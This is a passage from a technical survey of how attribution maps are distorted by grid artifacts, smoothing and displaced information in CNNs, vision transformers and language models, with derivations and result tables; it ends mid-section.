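| 16 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

For integrated gradients, agreement with Grad-CAM peaks at a blur of about 32 pixels. This is close to the width of the effective receptive field that Kim and colleagues measured in VGG-16, and it fits Rao and colleagues' suggestion that a local sum over the right area recovers what that area contributed. On VGG11, localization scores kept improving up to 64 pixels, after agreement with Grad-CAM had started to fall.

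Most of the gain probably comes from cancellation. Many filters in a network compare neighbouring pixels, for instance by multiplying one by 1 and the next by −1, so a raw map contains many pairs of scores with opposite signs. If the two pixels have brightness 100 and 90, gradient times input gives them scores of +100 and −90, although the filter's output is only 10.

The grid test counts only positive scores, so these pairs distort it. Suppose the scores in the target image alternate between +11 and −9, and those in the other three images alternate between +9 and −11. The target then has 11 out of every 38 points of positive score, or 29 percent, barely above the 25 percent of a uniform map. A wide blur turns the target's scores into about +1 and all the others into about −1, which raises the target's share of the positive score to nearly 100 percent.

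The blur left each image's total unchanged but cancelled the large opposing scores, which made the small net difference visible. Blurring a map that recorded only the size of each score would not have revealed this difference, because the average size is 10 in all four images before and after blurring. Rao and colleagues saw the same separation in practice when they used a wide blur, with positive scores gathering on the target and negative ones elsewhere.

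The net score is reasonable for questions about regions, but it hides conflict. A region with +100 and −90 looks the same as one with only +10. Blurring also causes leakage in the strict sense. It slightly reduced localization in the DiFull test, where the other images can't affect the output. With the 64-pixel blur, a score spread evenly over one image would lose about a fifth of its total to the other three.

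### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad also produces smoother maps, but it doesn't blur them. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \eta_i) \;\approx\; \nabla\,(f * g_\sigma)(x), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The right side is the gradient of the network's function $f$ after it is blurred with a Gaussian $g_\sigma$. The blur is over pixel values, not positions in the image. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* analyses this by frequency $\omega$, which measures how fast the output varies as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient multiplies the component at each frequency by a factor proportional to $\omega$, and the noise multiplies it by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. The product peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$ and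 is small at very low and very high frequencies, so SmoothGrad is a band-pass filter whose band moves to lower frequencies as the noise increases.

For example, $f(t) = t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ has a slope of 11 at zero. The slope averages about 7 over noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 1 over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The scores therefore depend heavily on the noise level the user chooses. The same paper proves that a variant averaging squared gradients can give contradictory results when the noise level changes, and proposes averaging over a range of noise levels.

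Like integrated gradients, SmoothGrad can't remove a grid caused by strides, but it softens the speckle from max pooling. Suppose the two largest values in a window are 7.0 and 6.9, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each. The first is then larger about 56 percent of the time, so the average gradient is split almost evenly between the two positions.

Measurements in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. The paper computes the average spatial frequency of a map, weighted by its power spectrum. SmoothGrad lowered this average by 27 percent on a small convolutional network with ReLUs, but by only 6 percent on a ResNet-50 and less than 1 percent on a ViT-B/16. The average covers all frequencies, so it doesn't isolate the grid, but most of the fine detail in the ResNet-50's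 gradient clearly survived.

The paper's main argument is that smoothing has a price. A smoothed map is in effect the gradient of some surrogate function $\tilde f$, and the "explanation gap" measures how far that gradient is from the real one:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \big\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \big\rVert_2^2 \, dx .$$

The surrogate is usually unknown, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in average frequency as a proxy. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had by far the largest gap, 0.130 in their units, compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad.

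The definition is sensible, but the stand-in measures faithfulness poorly because a power spectrum doesn't record where anything is, which the paper lists as an advantage. In an image of a dog and a cat, moving the whole map from the dog to the cat would leave its average frequency unchanged, so the measured gap would be zero. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's cell values before its ReLU add up to the class score, yet it gets the worst result, largely because its map is smooth.

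### A stand-in network with smoother gradients

Herdt and colleagues address the grid at the strided layers, and their simplest method leaves the predictions unchanged. Whenever the gradient passes back through a strided convolution, they average four copies of it, shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis. Along one axis, this multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by $\cos \pi f$, which is exactly zero for the two-pixel checkerboard and close to 1 for slow variation. Unlike FORGrad's cut-off, this method targets the grid, but it also made deletion scores 16 percent worse.

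Herdt and colleagues' other method is a surrogate network that replaces each strided convolution after the first with a stride-1 convolution, a bilinear reduction to half size, and another stride-1 convolution. They train each replacement to reproduce the original layer's output and freeze the rest of the network. They propose using the surrogate in place of the original network, so it has to be just as accurate.

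The surrogate imitates the original well. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.15 to 76.05 percent and the ResNet-34's from 73.29 to 73.12. For the ResNet-50, the changes in probability over all 1,000 classes added up to 0.09 per image on average.

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients, though, so the surrogate's map may still not match the original network's. The functions $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ and $t$ never differ by more than 0.01, yet their slopes at zero are 11 and 1. A surrogate could match every prediction almost perfectly and still depend on pixels differently. Both networks are available, so anyone could compute the explanation gap directly from its definition.

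The test scores show the same split as FORGrad's. With DeepLift maps of hidden layers, the surrogate's insertion scores were 2.1 percent better than the original's on average, and its deletion scores were 11.8 percent worse. On both ordinary ResNets, the best insertion score of any method and layer came from the surrogate and the best deletion score from the original. Herdt and colleagues think the original relies on fewer pixels because its strides make some count more than others. If so, the surrogate's smoother map obscures real differences in how much the original relies on each pixel.

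### Anti-aliased networks for chest X-rays

Arya and colleagues also rebuild the network, but they train it to make the diagnoses directly and not to imitate an existing network. They work with B-cos networks, whose own explanation of a chest X-ray often has a severe grid. They replace every stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by one of two operations that halve the resolution:

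- BlurPool blurs the result with a small fixed filter and then keeps every second value.
- ASAP takes the Fourier transform, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can represent, tapers them to avoid ripples, and transforms back.

BlurPool and ASAP also reduce grid patterns in the gradient. BlurPool's backward pass inserts zeros between the gradient values, then applies the same blur as the forward pass, which fills the gaps. ASAP's backward pass sets the missing high frequencies to zero, so no false copies appear.

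They trained every version with three random seeds on each of five folds of the data, for 15 runs per result. The RSNA data set has labels for whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and VinBigData covers 14 findings. In both, radiologists drew boxes around the affected areas. One measure is the share of the map's positive score that falls inside a box. The other is the overlap between the boxes and the region of pixels above half of the map's range, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. All values are percentages.

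| Data and network | Share: B-cos | Share: BlurPool | Share: ASAP | Overlap: B-cos | Overlap: BlurPool | Overlap: ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 18.6 | 20.1 | 21.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| VinBigData, ResNet-50 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-tiny | 12.3 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
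| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-base | 13.2 | 16.2 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Arya and colleagues report a significant gain in overlap in every comparison, although for ASAP on ConvNeXt-tiny the two averages are the same to one decimal place. The share of positive score rose in only six of the ten comparisons. It fell in the other four, including both on RSNA with the ResNet-50, where overlap had roughly doubled.

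The two measures can disagree because overlap depends on the grid. Suppose all of a map's score is inside the box, but a stride has left a nonzero score on only one pixel in four. Its share is 100 percent and its overlap is 25 percent. If the grid disappears and the score fills the box evenly, overlap rises to 100 percent even though no score has crossed the edge of the box. One should therefore expect a cleaner texture to roughly double overlap, even if the map is no better at finding the pneumonia.

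Grad-CAM's results on the same networks support the same conclusion. On the three B-cos versions of the ResNet-50, its smooth maps had overlaps of 17.3, 15.7 and 22.9 percent on RSNA, well above those of the networks' own explanations, but a smaller share of their positive score fell in the boxes, between 15 and 18 percent. A simple control would be to blur the original B-cos maps by a few pixels and measure their overlap again. If the overlap also rose to about 10 percent, the gain would not have required a new network.

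### A clean map of a different network

The rebuilt networks also produce different diagnoses. On RSNA with the ResNet-50, the B-cos network found 74.8 percent of the pneumonia cases, while the BlurPool version found 79.2 percent at slightly lower overall accuracy. On VinBigData, mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the images for each finding, fell from 53.5 to 47.8 percent with BlurPool and to 47.6 percent with ASAP. Some differences between the maps may therefore reflect real differences in which parts of the image the networks use.

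A map of the rebuilt network is therefore not reliable evidence about the original. Suppose a hospital already uses a classifier that has learned to recognise pneumonia partly from a label in the corner of the film. A rebuilt and retrained version might ignore the label, and its clean map would show only the lungs. The hospital would learn that the new network is sound, but nothing about the one it uses. If it switches to the new network, the clean map is the right one to look at, but the hospital still needs to check whether the new network diagnoses well enough.

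The same applies to networks with smoother activations. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth version, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, and trained new networks. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average frequency of the small network's raw gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU version. The explanation gap is zero because the map is the exact gradient of the new network, but it is not the gradient of the ReLU network, even though both learned from the same images.

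## Patch grids and displaced information in vision transformers

ViT-B/16 has only one strided layer, the patch embedding that turns each square of 16 × 16 pixels into a patch token. Its gradient maps still often have a visible grid, with seams every 16 pixels. Attention causes a separate problem by moving information between patch tokens. A token in a late layer may contain information about another part of the image, so a map that assigns the token's score to its original patch puts the evidence in the wrong place.

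### Why gradients have seams every 16 pixels

Let $x_p$ be the 768 colour values of patch $p$. The embedding multiplies them by a matrix $E$ and adds a bias and a position code, which gives the token $z_p$. The patch's pixels can affect the class score $S$ only through $z_p$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = E^\top g_p, \qquad g_p = \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_p}.$$

Each row of $E$ holds one weight per colour value, so you can display it as a 16 × 16 picture, or filter. The gradient of a patch is a sum of these filters, each multiplied by one entry of $g_p$. Every patch uses the same filters with different multipliers. If all the tokens had the same gradient, the map would repeat exactly every 16 pixels.

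Real token gradients $g_p$ differ from patch to patch, and in ViT-B/16 $E$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, so its filters could in principle add up to any pattern. The repetition still appears in the average over patches. Let $e_u$ be the column of $E$ with the weights for colour value $u$, and let $C$ be the average of $g_p g_p^\top$ over all patches. The average squared gradient at $u$ is then $e_u^\top C \, e_u$, so a position with small weights tends to get a small gradient in every patch, whatever the picture shows there.

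The seams come from the jump between one token's gradient and the next. Suppose a row of pixels has patches four pixels wide and the embedding has two filters, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−3, −1, 1, 3). If the token gradients of three patches are (2, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1), the pixel gradients are

$$-1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 5 \;\big|\; -1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 5 \;\big|\; 4,\ 2,\ 0,\ -2.$$

Within a patch, the gradients of neighbouring pixels differ by 2 because the pixels share a token gradient and the filters are smooth. At the first patch boundary, the gradient drops from 5 to −1, even if nothing in the image changes there.

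The patch embedding is a convolution whose stride equals its window size, so its windows never overlap. Like the checkerboards in convolutional networks, the grid pattern in the gradient map is part of the exact derivative, but it follows the patch grid rather than the image content. Averaging over 16 × 16 pixels would remove the repeating part, but it would leave the map with little more detail than the 196 tokens.

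### Moving the picture against the grid

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove the grid while keeping detail finer than a patch. They start from the fact that each layer of a transformer multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. In one variable, such a layer is $f(t) = w(t)\,t$, with the derivative

$$f'(t) = w(t) + w'(t)\,t .$$

The first term is the multiplier that the layer actually applied. The second, which they call operator variation, measures how the multiplier would change with the input, and it can be much larger. If $w(t) = 1 + 0.01 \sin(1000t)$, the multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near $t = 1$ the derivative swings between about −9 and 11. DAVE keeps only the first term:

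1. Treat the attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates as constants during the backward pass. The result, $W$, has one weight for each colour value of the image.
2. Repeat this for altered copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to a tenth of the image's width and height and, half the time, mirrored. Then undo the movement on $W$.
3. Add random noise to the pixels of every copy.
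4. Average over 50 copies and multiply the average by the original image.

With $\tau$ for the movement and $\epsilon$ for the noise, the map is

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(x + \epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot x .$$

Averaging over moved copies of the picture weakens the grid pattern because the grid stays in place while the picture moves. Once the movement is undone, evidence that followed the picture lines up across the copies, while the grid lands somewhere different each time. Shifts of up to 22 pixels either way span almost three patches. Averaged over all of these shifts, a fixed pattern with a period of 16 pixels keeps about 6 percent of its amplitude. With only 50 random shifts, about 14 percent would typically remain by chance, though away from the centre the rotations reduce this further.

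Freezing the multipliers leaves out a patch's influence on them. Suppose a dog's collar adds nothing to the class score directly but makes the class token attend to the dog's face in the next layer. Removing the collar would lower the score, but DAVE gives the collar no credit for directing attention because it treats the attention weights as constants.

Shifting the image can also cause leakage in the strict sense. If a network doesn't use the bottom rows of its input, shifting the image up moves some of their content into rows that it does use. Shifting the attribution map back then puts a nonzero score on pixels that cannot affect the original output.

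### DAVE's results

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on ViT-B/16 and three networks with the same layout but different training: DeiT and DeiT-III, which learned from labelled images, and DINO, which learned without labels. The table gives the share of positive score that falls on the target image in 2 × 2 grids and inside the object's box in single photographs. "Best other" is the highest share among six existing methods.

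| Network | Grid: gradient times input | Grid: best other | Grid: DAVE | Box: gradient times input | Box: best other | Box: DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 70.0 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

DAVE lost only on ViT-B/16 with boxes, where a relevance-propagation method beat it by 2.2 points. That method scores whole patches and enlarges its map with bilinear interpolation. Both tests favour smooth maps, so DAVE's lead over patch-level methods elsewhere is more impressive than its size suggests, although DAVE's own averaging also smooths its map.

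The paper compares the steps only in pictures, so it's less clear which one produced the gains. SmoothGrad, which averages the ordinary gradient over noise, scored within two points of gradient times input on all four networks in the grid test, so noise averaging alone seems to do little. Averaging gradient times input over the same rotations and shifts would show whether freezing the multipliers matters. Measuring the strength of the map's spectrum at 14 cycles per image, the frequency of the patch grid, would show directly how much of the grid each step removes.

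Two B-cos transformers provide indirect evidence about the patch embedding. One has a convolutional stem, a few ordinary convolutions before the transformer layers. Its built-in explanation scored 87.7 percent in the grid test, and DAVE raised this to 88.4. The other has no stem, and DAVE raised its score from 79.7 to 84.0 percent. DAVE thus improved the score more where the embedding was a single step, which fits the derivation, but the two networks may differ in other ways.

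### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

Removing the patch grid from an attribution map doesn't correct scores that belong to a different part of the image. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that some patch tokens in large vision transformers have far longer vectors than the rest. These high-norm tokens tend to lie on plain background and receive much of the class token's attention. They hold little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image. A map made from them may therefore highlight empty sky in a photograph of a dog.

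Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the experiments on more networks in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They trained linear classifiers to predict either a token's position or the image's class from a single last-layer token. High-norm tokens were the 2 percent with the largest norms in each network. All values are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Position: ordinary token | Position: high-norm token | Class: ordinary token | Class: high-norm token |
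|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

DINOv2-G, a giant network trained without labels, behaves as Darcet and colleagues described. DeiT3-M (trained on labelled images) and OpenCLIP-B (trained on captioned images) are much smaller but also keep global information in high-norm tokens. DINOv2-S shows almost no difference in the class test, as expected for a network without real outliers.

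The original account fits Swin and PVT poorly. PVT-b2's perfect position score may reflect its small grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, 2 percent is about one token per image, and if that token always sits in the same cell, predicting its position is trivial.

The results for ordinary tokens matter more for attribution. In DeiT3-M, one randomly chosen ordinary token is enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 in 69 percent of images. A single 16 × 16 patch could hardly contain that much evidence, so most of it must have come from elsewhere in the image. High norms make a few tokens with displaced information easy to spot, but tokens with normal norms carry it too.

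Displacement is a problem for maps that stop at a late layer and assign each token's score to its original patch. It does not affect a gradient computed at the pixels in the same way, because the backward pass goes through the attention layers and returns the score to the pixels the information came from.

Baxevanakis and colleagues argue that artifacts in attention maps are distinct from high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-L, they found patches with extreme attention but ordinary norms. This may be because they measured norms after the last layer, where DINOv2-L's outlier norms drop sharply, whereas that layer's attention depends on the tokens that enter it.

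### Registers, with and without training

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network can store global information there instead of in the background. In the reproduction, DINOv2-G's attention maps lost their artifacts, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.9 to 87.3 percent.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, add a register to a finished network. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high norms appear in layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons there are consistently very active at those positions. The method has three steps:

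1. Run the network on many images and find the neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm positions.
2. Append an extra token of zeros to the input.
3. For each of these neurons, copy its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation at all other tokens to zero.

The high norms then move to the extra token. Jiang and colleagues could also move them to any chosen patches, including patches arranged in the shape of a heart, which is strong evidence that the neurons determine where the outliers appear. Silencing the neurons without adding a token cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent, so the network depends on having the outliers somewhere.

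Their experiment with misleading text suggests that an outlier token keeps almost none of its patch's content. A word written across an object can make CLIP, the type of network that OpenCLIP reproduces, name the word instead of the object. These attacks succeeded in 50.5 percent of cases. When the researchers moved the outliers onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6 percent).

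### Attention from patches to the class token

Neither kind of register explains how global information gets into the patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces much of it to the class token. Patches attend to the class token as well as to each other, and each time they attend to it, they add part of its content to their own vectors.

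A simplified model shows how this adds up. Suppose every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, and the class token keeps its direction and doubles in length at each layer. Leave out everything else except attention and the skip connection. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between a patch token and the class token at layer $\ell$, divided by the class token's length. Then

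$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\rho_\ell .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, five layers reduce the relative distance to at most a third of its starting value. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model explains why patches come to resemble the class token, but not why only a few of them develop huge norms.

In DINOv2-L, the order of events fits their account. They tracked background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch on the object did. These patches first attended unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, with a weight reaching 0.40. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on these patches around layers 18 to 20.

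To test for cause and effect, Ma and colleagues capped the attention from patches to the class token in every layer and divided the excess among the other tokens. The class token could attend to the patches as before.

| Cap on attention to the class token (DINOv2-L) | Norm of outlier patches | Norm of other background patches | Class-token attention on outlier patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.29 |
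| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.12 |

The graded response is good evidence that this attention helps create the outliers. In the larger DINOv2-G, a cap of zero reduced their norm from 478 to 53, about the level of an ordinary patch. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the norm fell only from 109 to 89, so the outliers there must have a different main cause.

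Ma and colleagues chose the outliers in the unmodified network and then followed the same patches, so they could have missed new outliers elsewhere. A few of these would not have raised the average for other patches much. Reporting the highest norm of any patch, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show whether any appeared.

### Do the repairs improve attribution?

The closest thing to an attribution test in this research turns the class token's last-layer attention into a map, marks the patches above a threshold as object, and measures their overlap with the object's true outline. Most of the other tests concern dense prediction, such as labelling every pixel, or object discovery, which finds the main object by comparing patch tokens.

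Ma and colleagues compared registers with three repairs of their own. The first blocks attention from patches to the class token. The second also removes the class token's typical content from the patches, using directions they identified from 500 images. The third blocks the same attention after brief further training. In the table, both columns for each network are percentages, and object discovery was measured on PASCAL VOC 2007.

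| Change to the network | DINOv2-L: attention map | DINOv2-L: object discovery | DINOv2-G: attention map | DINOv2-G: object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 60.1 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| Trained registers | 52.0 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| Register added afterwards | 64.6 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 62.2 |
| Attention blocked | 59.3 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Blocked, class content removed | 61.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
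| Blocked after further training | 64.8 | 65.7 | – | – |

Every change improved object discovery, but trained registers made DINOv2-L's attention map worse by this measure. Jiang and colleagues also found this on the same photographs, with an overlap of 38.3 percent without registers and 33.9 percent with them. Adding a register after training raised their overlap by only 0.6 points, to 38.9 percent, compared with a gain of 9.4 points in Ma and colleagues' test. The two tests evidently used different settings, which heavily affect the size of the gain. On OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues' register raised the overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 percent but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0 to 74.2 percent.

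These scores measure localization, not faithfulness. None of the three register papers reports deletion tests or checks whether gradient-based maps improve. Like attention rollout, this attention map is the same for every class.

Results on OpenCLIP suggest that high norms aren't the main obstacle to accurate local information. Blocking attention to the class token barely reduced the norms, yet it raised the overlap in a pixel-labelling test on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 33.4 to 40.5 percent. Adding a register raised it only to 35.1 percent. The difference could be because much of the displaced information is in ordinary tokens, which a register doesn't affect.

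All of these repairs change the network's computation, so a cleaner map describes the repaired network. The original attention map may be correct about the tokens. If the class token gets a summary of the dog from a token over the sky, the map is right to show high attention there, but this doesn't mean that the sky's pixels mattered. A simple check is to replace the pixels under an outlier token with similar sky and, in a separate test, delete the token in a late layer. If only the deletion changes the class score, the token's evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

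### Grad-CAM under linear attention

Displacement may also explain why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. Ordinary attention computes a separate weight for every pair of positions, and a few weights can dominate. Linear attention saves time by replacing the exponential in those weights with a product of two feature vectors, $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$. The output at position $i$ becomes

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)} ,$$

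where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the usual query, key and value vectors. Both sums are the same for every position, so all positions read from one shared summary of the image.

In the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's peak on EfficientViT-B2 fell inside the object's box in 55 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for a random point. Swin's final grid is also 7 × 7 cells, so grid size does not explain the result. In 20 images, the standard deviation of feature strength across the grid was 0.29 of the mean for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that linear attention gives every cell information from the whole image and makes feature strength more uniform, which misplaces Grad-CAM's peak.

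Access to the whole image can't by itself explain Grad-CAM's result on EfficientViT-B2, because the tokens of ViT-B/16 also combine information from the whole image and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there. A more specific explanation is that the features are flat, meaning they vary little across the image. Grad-CAM's maps were more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 than on any of the other seven networks, although flat features might be expected to produce flat maps. This is possibly because Grad-CAM adds up channels with positive and negative weights. If the channels are nearly flat, most of the sum may cancel, so that the position of the peak depends on small differences that have little to do with the object.

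VarGrad, which computes its scores at the pixels, hit the box in 92 percent of images on the same network. This suggests that EfficientViT does use the object, but that its last grid is a poor source of evidence for this. Shared channel weights could also contribute, and a HiResCAM map of the same grid would help test that.

### More than 100 maps called Grad-CAM

In a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's main free choice is the layer. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list the additional choices that a transformer requires:

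- The values to use within a layer. They identify six candidates, including the normalized tokens, the attention matrix and the layer's final output.
- The gradient that sets the channel weights, which can be the class token's gradient or the average over the patch tokens.
- The treatment of attention heads, which one can combine before or after Grad-CAM's ReLU.

Combining the twelve layers of ViT-B/16 with six sets of values and two kinds of weight already gives 144 possible maps. Wall and colleagues produced such maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some marked the dog, some marked the surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of the dog. Maps from middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. Several last-layer maps were nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token.

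They then examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did, and these contained 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The maps were only illustrations in 135 papers, while 17 papers used them for quantitative evaluation and 23 used them as a component of a larger system. The search covered only three publication sources, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

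The choice of layer also determines how much displacement a map can contain. Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last layer of ViT-B/16, where tokens arrive after eleven rounds of attention. Tokens from an early layer correspond more closely to their own patches, but their link to the class score is less direct. If a paper reports using Grad-CAM without naming the layer, readers can't tell which compromise it made.

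### Image tokens in vision-language models

Of the 175 papers, 54 applied Grad-CAM to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. In some of these models, text tokens attend to image tokens. The attention matrix has one row per text token and one column per image token, so each word can have its own map of the picture. Later values in the same layer belong to the text tokens, so they cannot be arranged as an image. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for every word at every layer of BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption matches a picture. The location of the highlighted region varied substantially with both the word and the layer.

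Displaced information can carry over from the image encoder to the language model. Jiang and colleagues examined LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which passes image tokens from a CLIP encoder to a language model. When they averaged the language model's attention from the answer token to the image tokens over all layers and heads, the encoder's outliers stood out in the maps. Adding a register to the encoder, based on 100 of its roughly 100,000 neurons, removed the outliers and left the model's average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

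The cleaned maps looked more informative. For a question about the man closest to the camera, the map showed that the model had attended to the wrong place. However, the paper's only evidence is pictures. A register also removes only the outliers, and the remaining image tokens have still passed through the whole encoder, so attention to one of them doesn't establish that the language model used the content of the corresponding patch.

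## Whether token scores in language models spread

Each token enters a language model as an embedding, a vector from a fixed table that does not depend on the surrounding tokens. The token keeps its own position through every layer, so token scores may not spread the way pixel scores do. Whether they do depends on which causes of misplaced scores in images also exist in text, and on the layer at which a method computes its scores.

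### Which causes carry over from images

| Cause in image maps | Standard language model |
|---|---|
| Software enlarges a coarse grid | Absent, because every layer has one position per token |
| Strides and pooling drop samples | Absent |
| A cell's receptive field is larger than its footprint | Present, because a position can contain information from every earlier token |

The first two rows have exceptions. Some models read single bytes and group them into longer units, and others merge neighbouring tokens partway through the network to save computation. If four bytes share one internal vector and a method copies that vector's score to all four, the method is doing nearest-neighbour enlargement with a footprint of four bytes. If a strided convolution does the grouping, the gradients of single bytes can contain a pattern that repeats every four bytes, for the same reason that pixel gradients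 can contain a repeating pattern. It is an open question whether these effects are large enough to matter in text.

In ordinary models, only the third cause remains, and it affects only some methods. Input gradients, integrated gradients and deletion score each token as it enters the network. Other methods score a hidden position, meaning the vector at that position in a later layer, and then colour the word that started there. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $h_j$ the vector at position $j$ in some later layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output $S$ is

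$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j \ge i} \left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}.$$

An input method uses the left side. A hidden-position method uses only the last factor and omits the preceding matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each token affects each position.

In the fragment "the key to the cabinets", for example, an early layer might copy the fact that "key" is singular to the position of "cabinets", and the model might use that copy to predict the verb. A map of a later layer would then peak at "cabinets", and a reader might conclude that the distractor had misled the model. An input gradient would trace the information back to "key".

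The problem is extreme in the last layer, where a text generator predicts the next word from the vector at the last position alone. The gradient at every other position is therefore zero, and a map of that layer gives the whole score to the last token, whatever the text.

### Scores that must be zero

Ferrando and colleagues write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as a sum over positions $j \le i$. This restriction, the causal mask, applies in every layer of a text generator, so tokens after position $i$ cannot affect the output there, and any score they receive for it is leakage in the strict sense. Testing for this leakage doesn't require a special network like the masked VGG.

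Researchers can use the mask as a test by running the model on a complete sentence and explaining a prediction in the middle. In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the prediction after "cabinets" can't depend on "table". People usually compute a map on text that stops at the prediction, which leaves no later tokens to test.

The outcome is predictable for most methods:

- Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients pass, because exact gradients never leak.
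- Attention rollout passes. Its matrices have only zeros above the diagonal, and so does their product.
- Deleting single tokens passes, because deleting a later token changes nothing.
- Methods that delete random sets of tokens can fail. If "table" happens to be present more often in the samples that keep "key", it may get some of the credit. RISE did poorly on disconnected images for a similar reason.
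- Any smoothing along the row of scores fails if it carries score past the prediction.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the scores on earlier tokens are right. In the example with "key" and "cabinets", the wrongly marked word comes before the prediction, so the test would miss the error. Because the mask lets information move only to later positions, a hidden-position map can mark a token after the real source but never one before it.

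Some models also limit attention in certain layers to a window of recent tokens. If all $L$ layers had a window of $w$ tokens, tokens more than $L(w-1)$ positions back could not affect a prediction. With 12 layers and a window of 128, this limit is 1,524 tokens. The limit is the text equivalent of a theoretical receptive field. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive a bound on one token's influence on another that resembles the path counts for convolutional networks. They multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, add up the products, and scale the sum by a constant, so the influence is zero if no path connects the tokens.

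### Context mixing in a text of three tokens

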